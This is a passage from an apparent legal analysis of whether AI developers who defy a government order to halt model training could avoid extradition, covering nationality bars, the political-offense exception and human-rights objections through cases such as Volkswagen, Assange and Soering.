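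The closest corporate parallel is the Volkswagen diesel scandal, which American regulators made public in September 2015. The company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen and most of the people who had designed or approved the software were German, while many of the deceived customers and officials were American.

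Oliver Schmidt, a German citizen, had managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan. In January 2017, agents arrested him at Miami's airport as he was about to fly home from a Florida vacation. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The United States did not need to extradite him because he had traveled there himself.

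In May 2018, American prosecutors announced charges of conspiracy and wire fraud against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, but he was in Germany, whose constitution prevented his extradition. German prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2019, and his trial opened in Braunschweig in September 2024. It stopped within weeks, without a verdict, after he was injured in an accident at home. Winterkorn has denied wrongdoing.

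The two men fared differently mainly because Schmidt traveled while Winterkorn stayed at home. Their rank and the evidence had little to do with it. Similarly, if the three suspects moved to Germany and the research director were German, the director could stay indefinitely but would have to give up most foreign travel. The chief executive and the engineer would not have this protection.

But an employee without German citizenship would not necessarily end up in an American court. American prosecutors also charged Giovanni Pamio, an Italian manager at Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. The German constitution's limits on extraditing citizens did not protect him, but German police arrested him in July 2017 for their own investigation, and in 2023 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence. A country of refuge can often keep a case by prosecuting first.

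Germany eventually convicted some of the people whom the United States could not extradite. In May 2025 the court in Braunschweig found four former Volkswagen managers and engineers guilty of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. One was a former head of engine development whom American prosecutors had charged in 2017. The remaining cases continue. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke. Responsibility for the scandal is still unsettled, according to Brahmann's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026).

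### Trying the suspect at home

The German trials are an example of what lawyers call "extradite or prosecute", in which a country that refuses to surrender a suspect puts them on trial itself. Many treaties make this a duty. Under the European Convention on Extradition, a country that refuses to surrender a citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. The treaty between France and the United States has a similar rule.

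Despite its name, the duty only requires the authorities to consider the case. They can decide not to prosecute if the evidence is poor or their own law does not cover the conduct. The Sheinbein and Volkswagen cases reached court because murder and fraud are crimes in Israel and Germany as well as in the United States.

A German research director who defied an American halt order in Frankfurt would have committed no obvious crime under German law. The EU's AI Act imposes only fines and does not require companies to obey American orders. German prosecutors could review the American file and close the case, and Germany would have done everything the treaty required. The director would then avoid extradition as a German citizen and would not be tried in Germany, because there would be no offense to charge.

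If the training run were outside Germany, prosecutors would also need a law that applied abroad. German criminal law covers acts by Germans in other countries, but generally only if the act is also a crime where it happened. A German who directed a run entirely from Abu Dhabi and then returned to Berlin generally could not be prosecuted there unless the run was a crime in both Germany and the UAE.

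A trial in Germany would be more likely if the research director had also committed an ordinary crime. German prosecutors might be able to bring charges for lying to a cloud provider or destroying records, for example. They would need evidence from the United States in a form that a German court would accept, and American witnesses might have to travel. Many extradition treaties also prevent surrender once the country of refuge has tried the person for the same acts, so an acquittal or a small fine in Germany could protect the director from extradition even after a change of citizenship.

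For the duty to work, the countries concerned would have to create matching offenses, apply them to their citizens' work abroad and make the penalties serious. A halt treaty could require all three. These requirements would probably be easier to negotiate than an end to the nationality bar, since Germany, Brazil and the Emirates would each have to amend their constitutions to remove it.

### How many AI researchers the bar might protect

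The nationality bar could cover a large share of the people able to lead a major training run. No public register records their citizenship. The best-known estimate, by the think tank MacroPolo, is based on where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degrees. In 2022, 47% of the researchers in its top group, roughly the best fifth in the field, had first degrees from China and 18% from the United States. Among those working at American institutions, the shares were 38% and 37%.

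A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of these researchers have since become American. The figures are also four years old and cover people who publish papers, which many engineers at AI companies don't do. They still suggest that well over half of the field's leading researchers come from outside the United States, and that China, which never surrenders its citizens, is the largest source.

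Far fewer would be protected at any given moment, because the bar on surrendering citizens applies only while they are in their own country. A Chinese researcher in London has no more protection from an American request than a British researcher does. Most of those who moved to the United States have also stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

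A halt order could give AI researchers in the United States a reason to leave. Researchers from China, France or Germany could go home and be safe from extradition to the United States. Indian researchers could not count on the same protection, because India's treaty with the United States does not allow refusal on the ground of nationality. American, British and Canadian researchers would not be safe at home and might look for a country without an extradition treaty. A company planning to defy the order would therefore have reason to put a Chinese, French or German citizen in charge of the training run, in that person's own country, and to keep its American executives away from the work.

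## The political-offense exception

Even where treaty and nationality rules would allow surrender, developers who defied a halt order could invoke the political-offense exception, the rule that a country does not surrender a person for a political crime. They would have reason to try, because the order would be a government's decision on a disputed question. Their chances would depend on the country. Britain has abolished the exception, American courts usually require a violent uprising, and Swiss law is broad enough that the argument might succeed.

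### Why countries protect rebels

From its origins through the Middle Ages, extradition served mainly to return rulers' political enemies. The first known extradition treaty, between an Egyptian pharaoh and a Hittite king, dates from the thirteenth century BC, according to *Quinn v. Robinson* (1986), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on a suspected Irish Republican Army gunman. The American and French revolutions made resistance to governments more respectable, and in 1833 Belgium passed the first law against extraditing people for political crimes. By the 1850s, Belgian, French, English and American treaties included this exception.

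The court gives three reasons for the exception: people have a right to seek political change, failed rebels may not get a fair trial from the government they opposed, and other countries should stay out of such struggles. The first reason gives little support to an AI company that does not want to change the government. The third fits better, since a country that had chosen not to restrict AI might not want to take sides in an American dispute about it. But Arnell and Walker (2024) point out in *The resurrection of the political offence exception to extradition in UK law* that refusing extradition can also look like taking sides.

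### Treason, murder and training a model

Treaties do not define "political", so judges have had to define it. They usually distinguish pure political offenses from relative ones. Pure political offenses, such as treason, sedition and espionage, are aimed at the government and contain no ordinary crime. Countries generally do not extradite for them. Relative political offenses are ordinary crimes, such as murder or robbery, committed for a political purpose or in a political context. Nearly all the difficult cases concern relative offenses.

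Defying a halt order resembles pure political offenses such as treason and espionage in that the developers have disobeyed the government without robbing or injuring anyone. But the same is true of someone who runs a factory without a permit, and few people would call that a political crime. Unlike traitors and spies, who work against the state, a company that keeps training a model may only want to be left alone. The comparison with espionage would be stronger if the suspects had given the model to a rival government.

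Defying a halt order does not clearly fit the category of relative political offenses either, because a relative offense is an ordinary crime connected to a political act or aim, and defying the order involves no ordinary crime. Judges developed their tests for relative offenses in cases of violence, such as bombings and shootings of officials, and would have to adapt them to cases where the conduct was renting computer chips.

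### The need for an uprising

The English courts set the first test in *Castioni* (1890). Angelo Castioni had joined a crowd that stormed a government palace in Switzerland, and he had shot an official he did not know. The judges refused to extradite him because the killing was part of a political disturbance. Four years later, in *Meunier*, they surrendered a French anarchist who had bombed a café and a barracks. They reasoned that a political offense required two sides that each wanted to govern, and that anarchists opposed all government.

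American courts still follow *Castioni* closely. They require the crime to be connected to an uprising or other violent political disturbance taking place at the time. In *Quinn*, Britain wanted an American, William Quinn, for conspiring in an IRA bombing campaign and for murdering a London police constable in 1975. The court rejected his claim to the exception because there had been an uprising in Northern Ireland but none in England, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court OKs Extradition of IRA Member*.

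The exception has not protected people accused of financial crimes either. The Ninth Circuit cites cases in which other American courts allowed extradition for fraudulent bankruptcy and for embezzlement by officials, because there was no violent disturbance for those acts to be part of. The rule is just as strict when a crime has caused political upheaval. Neringa Venckiene, a former Lithuanian judge, faced charges in Lithuania over a custody battle for her niece. She argued that the affair had grown into protests and led to a new political party. According to Justia's summary of *Venckiene v. United States* (2019), the appeals court found that her actions had a political dimension but did not qualify for the exception without a violent disturbance or uprising.

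Suppose Britain issued a halt order and the three suspects moved their training run to California. Under the American test, it would not be enough for their lawyers to show that British politicians disagreed about the order and that thousands had marched against it. Even if the protests turned into an armed revolt, a commercial training run on another continent would probably be too loosely connected to it. In *Ezeta* (1894), a court held that the exception covered acts Salvadoran officials committed while fighting a revolution, but not an act committed four months before the fighting began.

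Critics say the American test excludes many acts of real political resistance. The court in *Quinn* replied that the Secretary of State can still refuse surrender, and that dual criminality already prevents extradition for anything the First Amendment protects. Dual criminality could therefore help a researcher whom Britain had charged merely for publishing a paper on training methods, but probably not someone who had carried out the training.

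### A quarrel with the government

British judges later stopped requiring an uprising. In 1954 they refused to return Polish seamen who had mutinied and sailed to England, because the men were escaping a regime that might have punished them for treason. The case most like a halt-order case is the House of Lords' *Schtraks v Government Of Israel And Others* (1962).

An Orthodox Jewish couple in Jerusalem refused to return their grandson to his parents, even after Israel's Supreme Court ordered them to, because they feared for his religious education. Israel accused the boy's uncle, Shalom Schtraks, of hiding him and lying to the court about it. Religious education was a major political issue in Israel, members of parliament debated the case, and a rabbi declared that people had a duty to help the grandfather. The House of Lords still held that his alleged offenses were not political.

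Lord Reid was willing to assume that Schtraks had done what he believed was right and that a whole political party agreed with him, but nothing suggested that Schtraks had been trying to change the government or its policy. Lord Reid accepted that a crime committed to force a change of policy could be political, even without public disorder. Viscount Radcliffe thought the fugitive had to be "at odds with the state" over an issue connected with the country's political control or government.

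The chief executive would have a better argument than Schtraks did, because the company defied a government policy, whereas the Israeli government had no policy on how the boy should grow up. If the chief executive had publicly promised to keep training until Congress repealed the order, the training run would look like an attempt to change the law. Developers who defy an order openly have the strongest claim to the exception, and they are also the hardest to charge with fraud or another ordinary crime, so prosecutors might have no charge to bring except violating the order.

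Most developers would not have such a clear political purpose. Prosecutors could show the court investor presentations, sales forecasts and messages about finishing before a competitor. An engineer might say that the work was just a job. A research director might sincerely believe that the model would cure diseases, but Schtraks was sincere too, and wanting to build something useful is different from wanting to change the law.

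The target of the political quarrel also matters. A New York court convicted a Taiwanese activist of trying to murder the son of Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek. The activist fled and later fought extradition from Britain to the United States. His movement wanted to overthrow Chiang's government and was not hostile to the United States. In 1973 a majority of the House of Lords judges held, according to vLex's *Cheng v Governor of Pentonville Prison*, that his crime was not political, because he had not been acting against the American government. A chief executive who said the run was necessary to stay ahead of China might have the same difficulty, since the quarrel would be partly with Beijing.

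The British test would also become harder to meet as more countries adopted halt orders. Viscount Radcliffe associated political offenses with cases in which a state wants someone for reasons other than enforcing the ordinary criminal law that countries have in common. An order to stop AI training might look like a peculiar national policy if only the United States had issued one, but once 40 countries had done so on safety grounds, a prosecution would look more like one for handling explosives without a license.

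### Weighing politics against the crime in Switzerland

Swiss courts ask whether the political side of an act outweighs its ordinary criminal side. Interpol uses a similar predominance test for Red Notices. In a leading 1961 case, France sought the extradition of Ktir, a member of Algeria's National Liberation Front, for a killing. The Swiss court considered whether the crime was driven by political passion, whether it was part of a struggle for power or an escape from dictatorship, whether it was closely connected to its political purpose, and whether the harm was proportionate to that purpose. The court allowed the extradition. In later cases, according to the Ninth Circuit, Swiss courts concentrated on whether the crime was the only way to achieve the goal and whether the goal was important enough to justify the danger.

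Halt orders are issued for fear that a model could cause enormous harm, so a training run may weigh heavily as a crime even if it has caused no deaths. To weigh the offense's criminal side against its political side, Swiss judges would have to decide how dangerous the run was, which is the question the order itself was about. The Ninth Circuit criticized the Swiss test for this kind of problem, because it makes judges rate the importance of political causes.

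The developers would also have trouble showing that they had no other way to achieve their goal, because they could have challenged the order in an American court or campaigned against it. If they mainly wanted to make money, there would be little political purpose to weigh.

The suspects would have other arguments under Swiss law. Switzerland's *Federal Act on International Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1981) also forbids extradition for acts that appear to be "directed against the national security" of the requesting state. This ban is separate from the rule on predominantly political acts, so the suspects would not need to prove a political motive. The Act also forbids extradition for breaking rules on currency, trade or economic measures. In 1984 Switzerland relied on an exclusion of this kind to refuse to surrender Marc Rich, a commodities trader whom the United States had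 charged with tax evasion and illegal dealings in Iranian oil.

These rules apply unless a treaty provides otherwise. Switzerland's treaty with the United States has its own exceptions, so a court would have to start with the treaty.

### How the national-security label could backfire

American officials would be tempted to call a forbidden training run a threat to national security. This would help them win support at home and might be legally necessary, both to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and to claim jurisdiction over the research director and the engineer, who are not American.

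Defense lawyers in Switzerland could cite all of this against extradition. They would argue that if the United States says the run threatened its national security, the offense falls within the Swiss exclusion. An order under the emergency-powers act could also look like a trade or economic measure. The proposed bans have the same weakness, because the Sanders-Casar bill and ControlAI's draft both define superintelligence partly by its ability to overcome a government. Someone accused of building a machine that could overthrow a government can more easily claim to be a political offender than someone accused of breaking a safety rule.

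Prosecutors could reasonably answer that an act can endanger national security without being directed against it. The chief executive wanted to build a better model and did not intend to weaken the United States. A Swiss court might accept this distinction, but the defense could argue that under the Act it is enough that the conduct "appears" to be directed against national security.

A government that expected to need extradition could avoid much of the problem by writing the offense as a public-safety law. The statute could compare forbidden training runs to unlicensed work with dangerous viruses, name death and injury as the harms it is meant to prevent, and apply to every developer regardless of nationality or purpose. This framing would matter less if the suspects were in the United States, where courts would still ask whether the offense was connected to an uprising.

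Charging an ordinary crime would also weaken the argument that the offense is political. In *Schtraks*, Lord Evershed remarked that if the boy's protectors had robbed a bank to pay for his upkeep, the robbery would not have been political either. A chief executive who lied to a cloud provider to hide the training run would be in much the same position. But when an act constitutes several offenses, Swiss law can bar extradition if one of them covers the whole act and is not extraditable. The defense could therefore argue that the lie was part of defying the halt order.

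### Treaties that exclude violence

Terrorism made the exception unpopular in the 1970s, and governments responded by listing crimes that could never count as political. The 1977 European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism lists hijacking, kidnapping, hostage-taking and the use of bombs or firearms that endanger people. Many later treaties have similar lists. European Union members abolished the exception among themselves when they introduced the European Arrest Warrant.

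None of the crimes on the 1977 list resembles a training run, so developers could claim the exception wherever it still exists. The Swiss statute goes a little further than the convention. It denies the exception to anyone who endangers lives as a means of extortion or duress, for example by causing a catastrophe. This could apply if the developers threatened to release a dangerous model unless the government lifted its order, but not if they merely kept training it.

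Countries could use a treaty to exclude halt-order offenses from the exception. Under the 2003 extradition treaty between the United States and Britain, an offense is not political if a multilateral agreement requires both countries to extradite or prosecute for it. A halt treaty that imposed this duty on both countries would remove the exception for these offenses without an amendment to the extradition treaty. The Swiss statute also denies the exception for crimes against humanity, the category MIRI has suggested for the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence.

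Where the exception does apply, it may protect people who had no political aims themselves. The exception in the European Convention on Extradition also covers offenses connected with a political offense. Ireland adopted similar wording in 1965, and its Supreme Court later refused to extradite Seán Bourke, who had helped the Soviet spy George Blake escape from a British prison. Bourke was not a communist and had acted out of friendship, but the court held that his own offense did not have to be political. On that reasoning, if a court accepted the chief executive's defiance as political, it might protect the engineer too.

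### Britain's missing exception

The suspects in London could not use any of these arguments. Parliament put the exception in the Extradition Act of 1870 and kept it in the 1989 Act, but left it out of the 2003 Act. Britain's treaty with the United States still forbids extradition for political offenses. The High Court ruled in 2024, in the case of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, that suspects cannot rely on this ban because Parliament never made the treaty part of British law. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Assange Press Summary* (2024), the treaty creates no personal rights that the courts can enforce.

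The same treaty therefore protects suspects differently in the United States and Britain. An American judge would consider whether the exception covers a developer wanted by Britain, though the developer would probably lose because there was no uprising, while a British judge would not consider the exception. Assange's lawyers pointed out, in a court filing published as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Grounds of Renewal*, that the laws of Canada, Germany, Italy and Spain, among others, still contain the exception. They added that Britain still signs treaties that include it, such as one with Morocco that took effect in 2022.

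Arnell and Walker want Parliament to restore a limited exception, based on the rule of law, human rights and democracy, for people wanted for non-violent and clearly political acts. A developer might qualify if an authoritarian government had used a halt order to silence opponents. A developer would find it harder to argue that an elected legislature had attacked democracy by stopping a dangerous experiment.

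### Requests meant to punish opinions

The UK Parliament kept a narrower protection in section 81 of the *Extradition Act 2003*. It concerns the reasons for the prosecution and the treatment the suspect can expect, so it can apply even to an ordinary crime such as fraud. A British judge must refuse extradition if the request's real purpose is to punish the suspect's political opinions, or if those opinions might lead to an unfair trial, punishment or detention after surrender. The same protection covers race, religion, nationality, gender and sexual orientation. Parliament wrote a matching rule for European warrants.

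The suspect has to show a connection between their opinions and the treatment they fear. They need to show only a "serious possibility" of that treatment after surrender, which is a lower standard than proving it more likely than not. A judge may still want a lot of evidence, as a recent American request shows.

In *USA v. San Diego* (2026), a Westminster Magistrates' Court case, the United States sought to extradite Daniel Andreas San Diego, whom it accused of bombing two California companies in 2003 because of their links to animal testing. He argued that the Trump administration would treat him as a left-wing terrorist and interfere in his trial. Two American defense lawyers gave evidence about dismissed prosecutors, presidential posts on social media and cases against the president's opponents. The judge rejected the argument, calling it speculation because none of the evidence concerned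 San Diego. He preferred the American prosecutors' written assurances, and noted that two grand juries had approved charges before the administration took office.

The chief executive therefore could not win merely by showing that the president disliked AI companies or had interfered in other trials. But some of the facts that reassured the judge in San Diego's case might be missing. The same administration could issue the halt order, choose whom to prosecute and bring the charges, all within a few months. If the president had also called for the chief executive's imprisonment by name, that would be evidence about this suspect in particular.

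Selective enforcement would be the most promising argument. Suppose five companies continued training after the order, and the government charged only the one whose chief executive had funded the opposition's election campaign. The defense would need to show, using evidence such as electricity records or the models the other four later released, that those companies had also exceeded the limit. It would also need evidence that officials knew this, and would have to rule out innocent explanations, such as that the charged company's training run was much larger or that the other four had stopped after a warning. Messages between officials discussing the chief executive's politics would be better evidence than any comparison of companies.

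Criticizing the halt order would not be enough to block extradition. A chief executive who denounced the order on television and then broke it could still face charges for breaking it. The extradition request would not be punishment for an opinion if the government also prosecuted companies that had kept quiet. An engineer with no known political opinions could instead argue that the request was punishment for nationality if prosecutors had charged only the company's foreign staff.

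Courts sometimes accept that an ordinary charge is part of a political campaign. In 1993 Malaysia asked Hong Kong, then under British rule, to help obtain evidence against Jeffrey Kitingan, an opposition politician facing corruption charges. An expert testified that the Malaysian government was campaigning against him and other leaders of his party. The judge refused the request and a higher court agreed, using Viscount Radcliffe's test from *Schtraks*.

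Swiss law also bars extradition when the request is made to punish political opinions. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit explains that only the Secretary of State, not a judge, can refuse a request as a pretext for punishing a political crime. If a developer fled to California to escape another country's halt order, extradition would therefore depend partly on what the American government thought of that order.

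## Refusal on human-rights grounds

All three suspects could also raise human-rights objections in a British court, whether the charge was defying the halt order or fraud. Most of these objections would probably fail against an American request for an offense with a 20-year maximum sentence, or succeed only until the United States promised to treat the suspect differently. A suspect with a serious mental illness or strong ties to Britain would have a better chance.

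### The rule against surrender to inhuman treatment

The rule comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Soering case* (1989). Virginia wanted to try Jens Soering, a German citizen arrested in England, for murdering his girlfriend's parents when he was 18. If sentenced to death, he could have spent six to eight years on death row before his execution. The court, which enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, held that Britain could not surrender him to face that.

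Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A country bound by the Convention may not surrender anyone if there are substantial grounds for believing that they would face a real risk of such treatment. The European Database of Asylum Law's *Soering v. The United Kingdom* explains that Britain was responsible for the foreseeable consequences of extraditing Soering to Virginia, even though it had no control over the prisons there.

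The protection against ill-treatment has no exceptions, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights has also ruled that a country may not weigh the danger a suspect poses against the risk of ill-treatment. The United States therefore could not argue that developers who might cause a catastrophe deserved less protection than ordinary fraudsters.

Virginia eventually agreed not to seek the death penalty, and Britain extradited Soering. According to EachOther's *The death row phenomenon*, he was convicted of murder and received two life terms. Virginia released him on parole in 2019.

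Virginia's promise was an assurance, a formal promise by the requesting state about how it will treat the person. *Othman v. the United Kingdom* (2012) concerned Britain's attempt to deport the preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan. The Strasbourg court said that judges assessing an assurance should consider how specific it is, whether the official making it can bind prison staff and local authorities, whether the country has kept earlier promises, and whether anyone can check that it keeps this one.

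### The assurances in Assange's case

The United States charged Julian Assange, an Australian, with 18 offenses for obtaining and publishing secret documents. In January 2021 a district judge in London refused to extradite him because there was a substantial risk that he would kill himself. She rejected his free-speech arguments, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Assange cannot be extradited, but free speech arguments dismissed* (2021).

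A month later the United States offered four assurances, described in the High Court's *USA v Assange summary* (2021). Two concerned the prison conditions that had worried the judge. The United States promised not to hold Assange at ADX Florence, its highest-security prison, or impose "special administrative measures", which severely restrict a prisoner's contact with other people. It kept the right to do either if his later behavior justified it. It also promised suitable medical and psychological treatment and agreed that he could serve any sentence in Australia.

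In December 2021 the High Court accepted these promises and reversed the refusal. It held that the district judge should have told the United States that she was leaning towards refusal, so that it could offer assurances before she ruled. Lord Justice Holroyde called the promises "solemn undertakings offered by one government to another", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Assange can be extradited from Britain, court rules* (2021). If the United States loses an extradition case over prison conditions, it can therefore expect to be allowed to offer assurances afterwards.

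The promise about special administrative measures might be harder to make in a halt-order case. If the training run were still under way, American officials might want to stop the research director from advising colleagues by prison telephone. They could instead promise to monitor the director's calls without imposing the full restrictions.

The American prosecutor in Assange's case had said he might argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not extend to foreigners. In March 2024 the High Court gave the United States three weeks to promise that Assange could rely on the amendment, that his nationality would not count against him at trial or in sentencing, and that he would not face the death penalty. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales, the court wanted the last promise because prosecutors could add a capital charge after he was extradited, and nothing would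 prevent a death sentence.

The United States promised only that Assange could "raise and seek to rely" on the First Amendment, because American courts would decide whether it applied. His lawyer objected that this was not the same as being able to rely on it, according to Assange Defense's *Julian Assange granted permission to appeal*. JURIST's *WikiLeaks founder Assange allowed to appeal extradition to US* (2024) reports that the judges found the assurances inadequate and allowed a full appeal on free speech and nationality. The appeal never took place because Assange pleaded guilty to one charge in June 2024 under a deal that let him go home.

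The United States could decide where to imprison Assange and whether to seek his execution, but it could not promise how an independent judge would interpret the Constitution. The research director and the engineer, who are not American, could raise the same problem by arguing that publishing training methods is protected speech. Prosecutors could avoid much of this problem by promising from the start not to argue that foreigners lack First Amendment rights. The chief executive could not claim this disadvantage because the chief executive is American.

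Free speech would be a weak objection to a charge of training a model. The High Court saw no severe violation in prosecuting Assange for ordinary crimes that did not directly concern expression. Training a model involves running chips for months, which is further from publishing than much of what Assange had done.

### Life sentences

In *Vinter* (2013), British murderers challenged life sentences that ruled out parole. The European Court of Human Rights held that a life sentence violates Article 3 unless it allows for a review and possible release if the prisoner has changed so much that further detention serves no legitimate purpose. Prisoners must also know from the start when the review can happen and what they must do to be considered for release.

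A year later, in *Trabelsi v. Belgium*, the court applied this whole standard to extradition. Belgium had sent Nizar Trabelsi, a Tunisian, to the United States to face terrorism charges, although the court had told it to wait. The court found a violation because no American procedure for reducing life sentences required officials to assess a prisoner's progress against criteria the prisoner knew at sentencing.

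The court overruled *Trabelsi* in *Sanchez-Sanchez v. the United Kingdom* (2022). It reasoned that a convicted murderer who wins a case like *Vinter* stays in prison while the country fixes its procedure, but a suspect who wins an extradition case may never stand trial. A suspect must now first show a real risk of receiving life without parole. If the suspect does, the court asks whether the requesting state has a way to review the sentence based on the prisoner's rehabilitation, behavior or other personal circumstances. The requesting state no longer has to explain at sentencing how a prisoner can earn release.

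The United States accused Ismail Sanchez-Sanchez, a Mexican, of jointly leading a drug-trafficking operation. Its sentencing guidelines recommended life, but four of his alleged accomplices had received between seven and 20 years, and judges in that part of Georgia went below the guidelines in about 65% of cases in 2019. Sanchez-Sanchez could not point to any similar defendant who had received life without parole, and the court unanimously allowed his extradition. A critic in Verfassungsblog (2022) argues that the new test undermines a right that is supposed to be absolute.

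The suspect has to prove the risk, so the test would be especially hard to meet in the first halt-order case, when there would be no earlier sentences to cite. The Sanders-Casar bill's 20-year maximum would rule out a life sentence on any one charge. With full credit for good behavior, a federal prisoner serves about 17 years of a 20-year sentence.

Prosecutors might bring several charges and ask for consecutive sentences, which could keep a middle-aged chief executive in prison until death. But in *Bijan Balahan v. Sweden* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights refused to block an American extradition request for a suspect who feared having to serve at least 61 years before parole. The court reasoned that the length depended on too many unknown factors and might be much shorter. Suspects can also argue that a sentence would be grossly disproportionate, but the court applies that test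 strictly.

If Congress raised the maximum to life but left the sentence to the judge, the suspects would still have difficulty proving a real risk of receiving that sentence. A mandatory life sentence would give them a much stronger argument. Congress abolished federal parole for crimes committed since November 1987, so a prisoner would have to seek clemency from the president or "compassionate release" from a court. Courts can grant compassionate release mainly for illness, old age and family emergencies, and rehabilitation alone is not enough. The English High Court accepted clemency and compassionate release as sufficient in *Hafeez* in 2020. The European Court of Human Rights did not have to decide the point in *Sanchez-Sanchez*. American prosecutors could avoid the question by charging an offense with a lower maximum.

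ControlAI's draft for Britain includes a life sentence, but a French court asked to surrender the engineer to Britain would have little reason to call it inhuman. A British judge who imposes life normally sets a minimum term, after which the Parole Board can release the prisoner. Britain's agreement with the European Union also lets a member state require a guarantee that Britain will either review the sentence, on request or within 20 years, or encourage clemency.

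### Prison conditions

In *Babar Ahmad* (2012), the Strasbourg court held that even long isolation at ADX Florence would not violate the rights of several terrorism suspects whom Britain wanted to extradite to the United States. An executive convicted of defying a halt order would probably go to a much less harsh prison. An objection based on US prison conditions would therefore be weak, unless the suspect had an illness that made confinement unusually harmful.

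Other states have more difficulty obtaining extradition. In February 2025 the High Court in London refused to extradite Sanjay Bhandari, an arms consultant wanted in India for tax evasion. It found a real risk that prisoners or officials in Delhi's Tihar jail would extort money from him with violence or threats. Wealthy AI executives who defied an Indian halt order and fled to Britain could make a similar argument. India might respond by naming a safer prison and letting British diplomats visit.

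Prison conditions in Britain can also be an obstacle to extradition. In 2023 a court in Karlsruhe, Germany, refused to extradite a man to Britain because of prison overcrowding, after British authorities had failed to provide satisfactory assurances. A promise to hold him in a specific cell at a named prison might have changed the result.

China would have the most difficulty persuading a European court to extradite a developer. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights blocked the extradition to China of a Taiwanese man accused of fraud. Reports of torture in Chinese detention were so consistent that he did not have to show he would be singled out. A developer who had defied a Chinese halt order could rely on this ruling in France or Italy, even if they faced only a short sentence and even though both countries have extradition treaties with China.

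### Illness and the risk of suicide

Gary McKinnon, a British man with Asperger's syndrome, broke into American military and NASA computers in 2001 and 2002 while looking for evidence of UFOs. In October 2012 Theresa May, then Home Secretary, blocked his extradition because he was likely to kill himself if sent to the United States. British prosecutors then decided not to charge him. Parliament has since removed the Home Secretary's power to refuse extradition on human-rights grounds, so suspects must now raise those grounds in court.

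In 2018 the High Court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, whom the United States had accused of stealing data from the US Army, NASA and other agencies. Love has Asperger's syndrome and suffered from severe depression. He lived in England with his parents and depended on them. The court held that extradition would be oppressive because of his health. It doubted that American prisons could keep him safe, since the isolation used to prevent suicide would probably make his condition worse.

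The Extradition Act's test is whether the person's physical or mental condition would make extradition "unjust or oppressive". In suicide cases, judges consider whether the illness would take away the person's ability to resist the impulse to suicide and whether the prison could prevent an attempt. Fear of a long sentence is not enough, so the chief executive would need evidence of a serious medical condition from psychiatrists, whom the American government's lawyers could cross-examine.

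A 20-year sentence could strengthen the medical evidence, and a life sentence could do so even more, but the defendant would still need a diagnosis. The objection also applies to each defendant separately, so if the research director won because of a severe illness, the United States could still extradite the other two.

Separation from family is a weaker argument. In Ian Norris's case in 2010, the UK Supreme Court said that the effect on family life would have to be exceptionally serious to outweigh the public interest in extradition. It repeated in *Andrysiewicz* (2025) that such arguments should rarely succeed. An engineer with young children in London would probably lose unless the children depended on the engineer for unusual care.

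### Unfair trials and secret evidence

A suspect can block extradition over trial fairness only by showing a real risk of a "flagrant denial" of justice. Judges have described this as a right being completely denied or nullified, so a difference between British and American procedure is not enough. In Assange's case, the High Court saw no arguable objection to American plea bargaining, jury selection or sentencing, or to officials' hostile remarks about him.

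Secret evidence could be important in a halt-order case. The government might have learned about the training run from an intelligence source, or might want to keep its tests of the model secret because they describe how to build a weapon. American law lets a judge replace secret documents with summaries, but only if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defense. If no fair substitute exists and the government refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge. A British court would probably leave the handling of secret evidence to the American judge, whether the maximum sentence was 20 years or life.

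ControlAI's draft could raise a different objection if Britain were the requesting state. The draft presumes that a substantial risk existed if the developer's work materially improved one of the listed dangerous skills. It also makes participants prove their innocence on several points. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the Strasbourg court allowed presumptions in criminal law within reasonable limits. British judges can often interpret such a rule so that the defendant only has to raise some evidence for a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. A French court would probably expect British judges to interpret the draft that way.

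### Laws too vague to obey

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishment under a law so unclear that people could not know, even with legal advice, what it prohibited. The suspects could argue that the proposed bans on superintelligence are this unclear. The American ban would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could "easily" modify to do so. In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not specify how many tasks would be enough, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

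The draft British definition depends on whether a system could overcome the authorities, which developers may not know until they have built and tested it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* instead covers systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". Defense lawyers could cite the difference as evidence that even supporters of a ban have no settled definition.

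A developer's argument that nobody could have foreseen the prosecution would probably fail in London. Assange made the same argument, but in *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* the High Court approved the district judge's reasoning that American courts already protect defendants from unclear laws. They can strike down a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" or interpret it more narrowly. The district judge gave the example of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence officer who sent secret satellite photographs to a British magazine. An American appeals court upheld his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury to read the law narrowly. It added that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it might be unclear for others.

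The Strasbourg court also expects professionals to take more care. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager who had illegally sold products that counted as medicines complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The court ruled against him, partly because people running a business can be expected to take legal advice about its risks. An AI company with its own lawyers would struggle to make the same argument.

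A clear halt order would weaken this objection further. Developers would know what to stop from the computing threshold in the American pause or the terms of a British emergency direction. Prosecutors could charge a breach of the order without having to prove that the model was superintelligent. A longer maximum sentence would not change the legal test. The objection would be stronger if the requesting state's courts could not narrow or strike down a vague law.

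### When Britain should hold the trial

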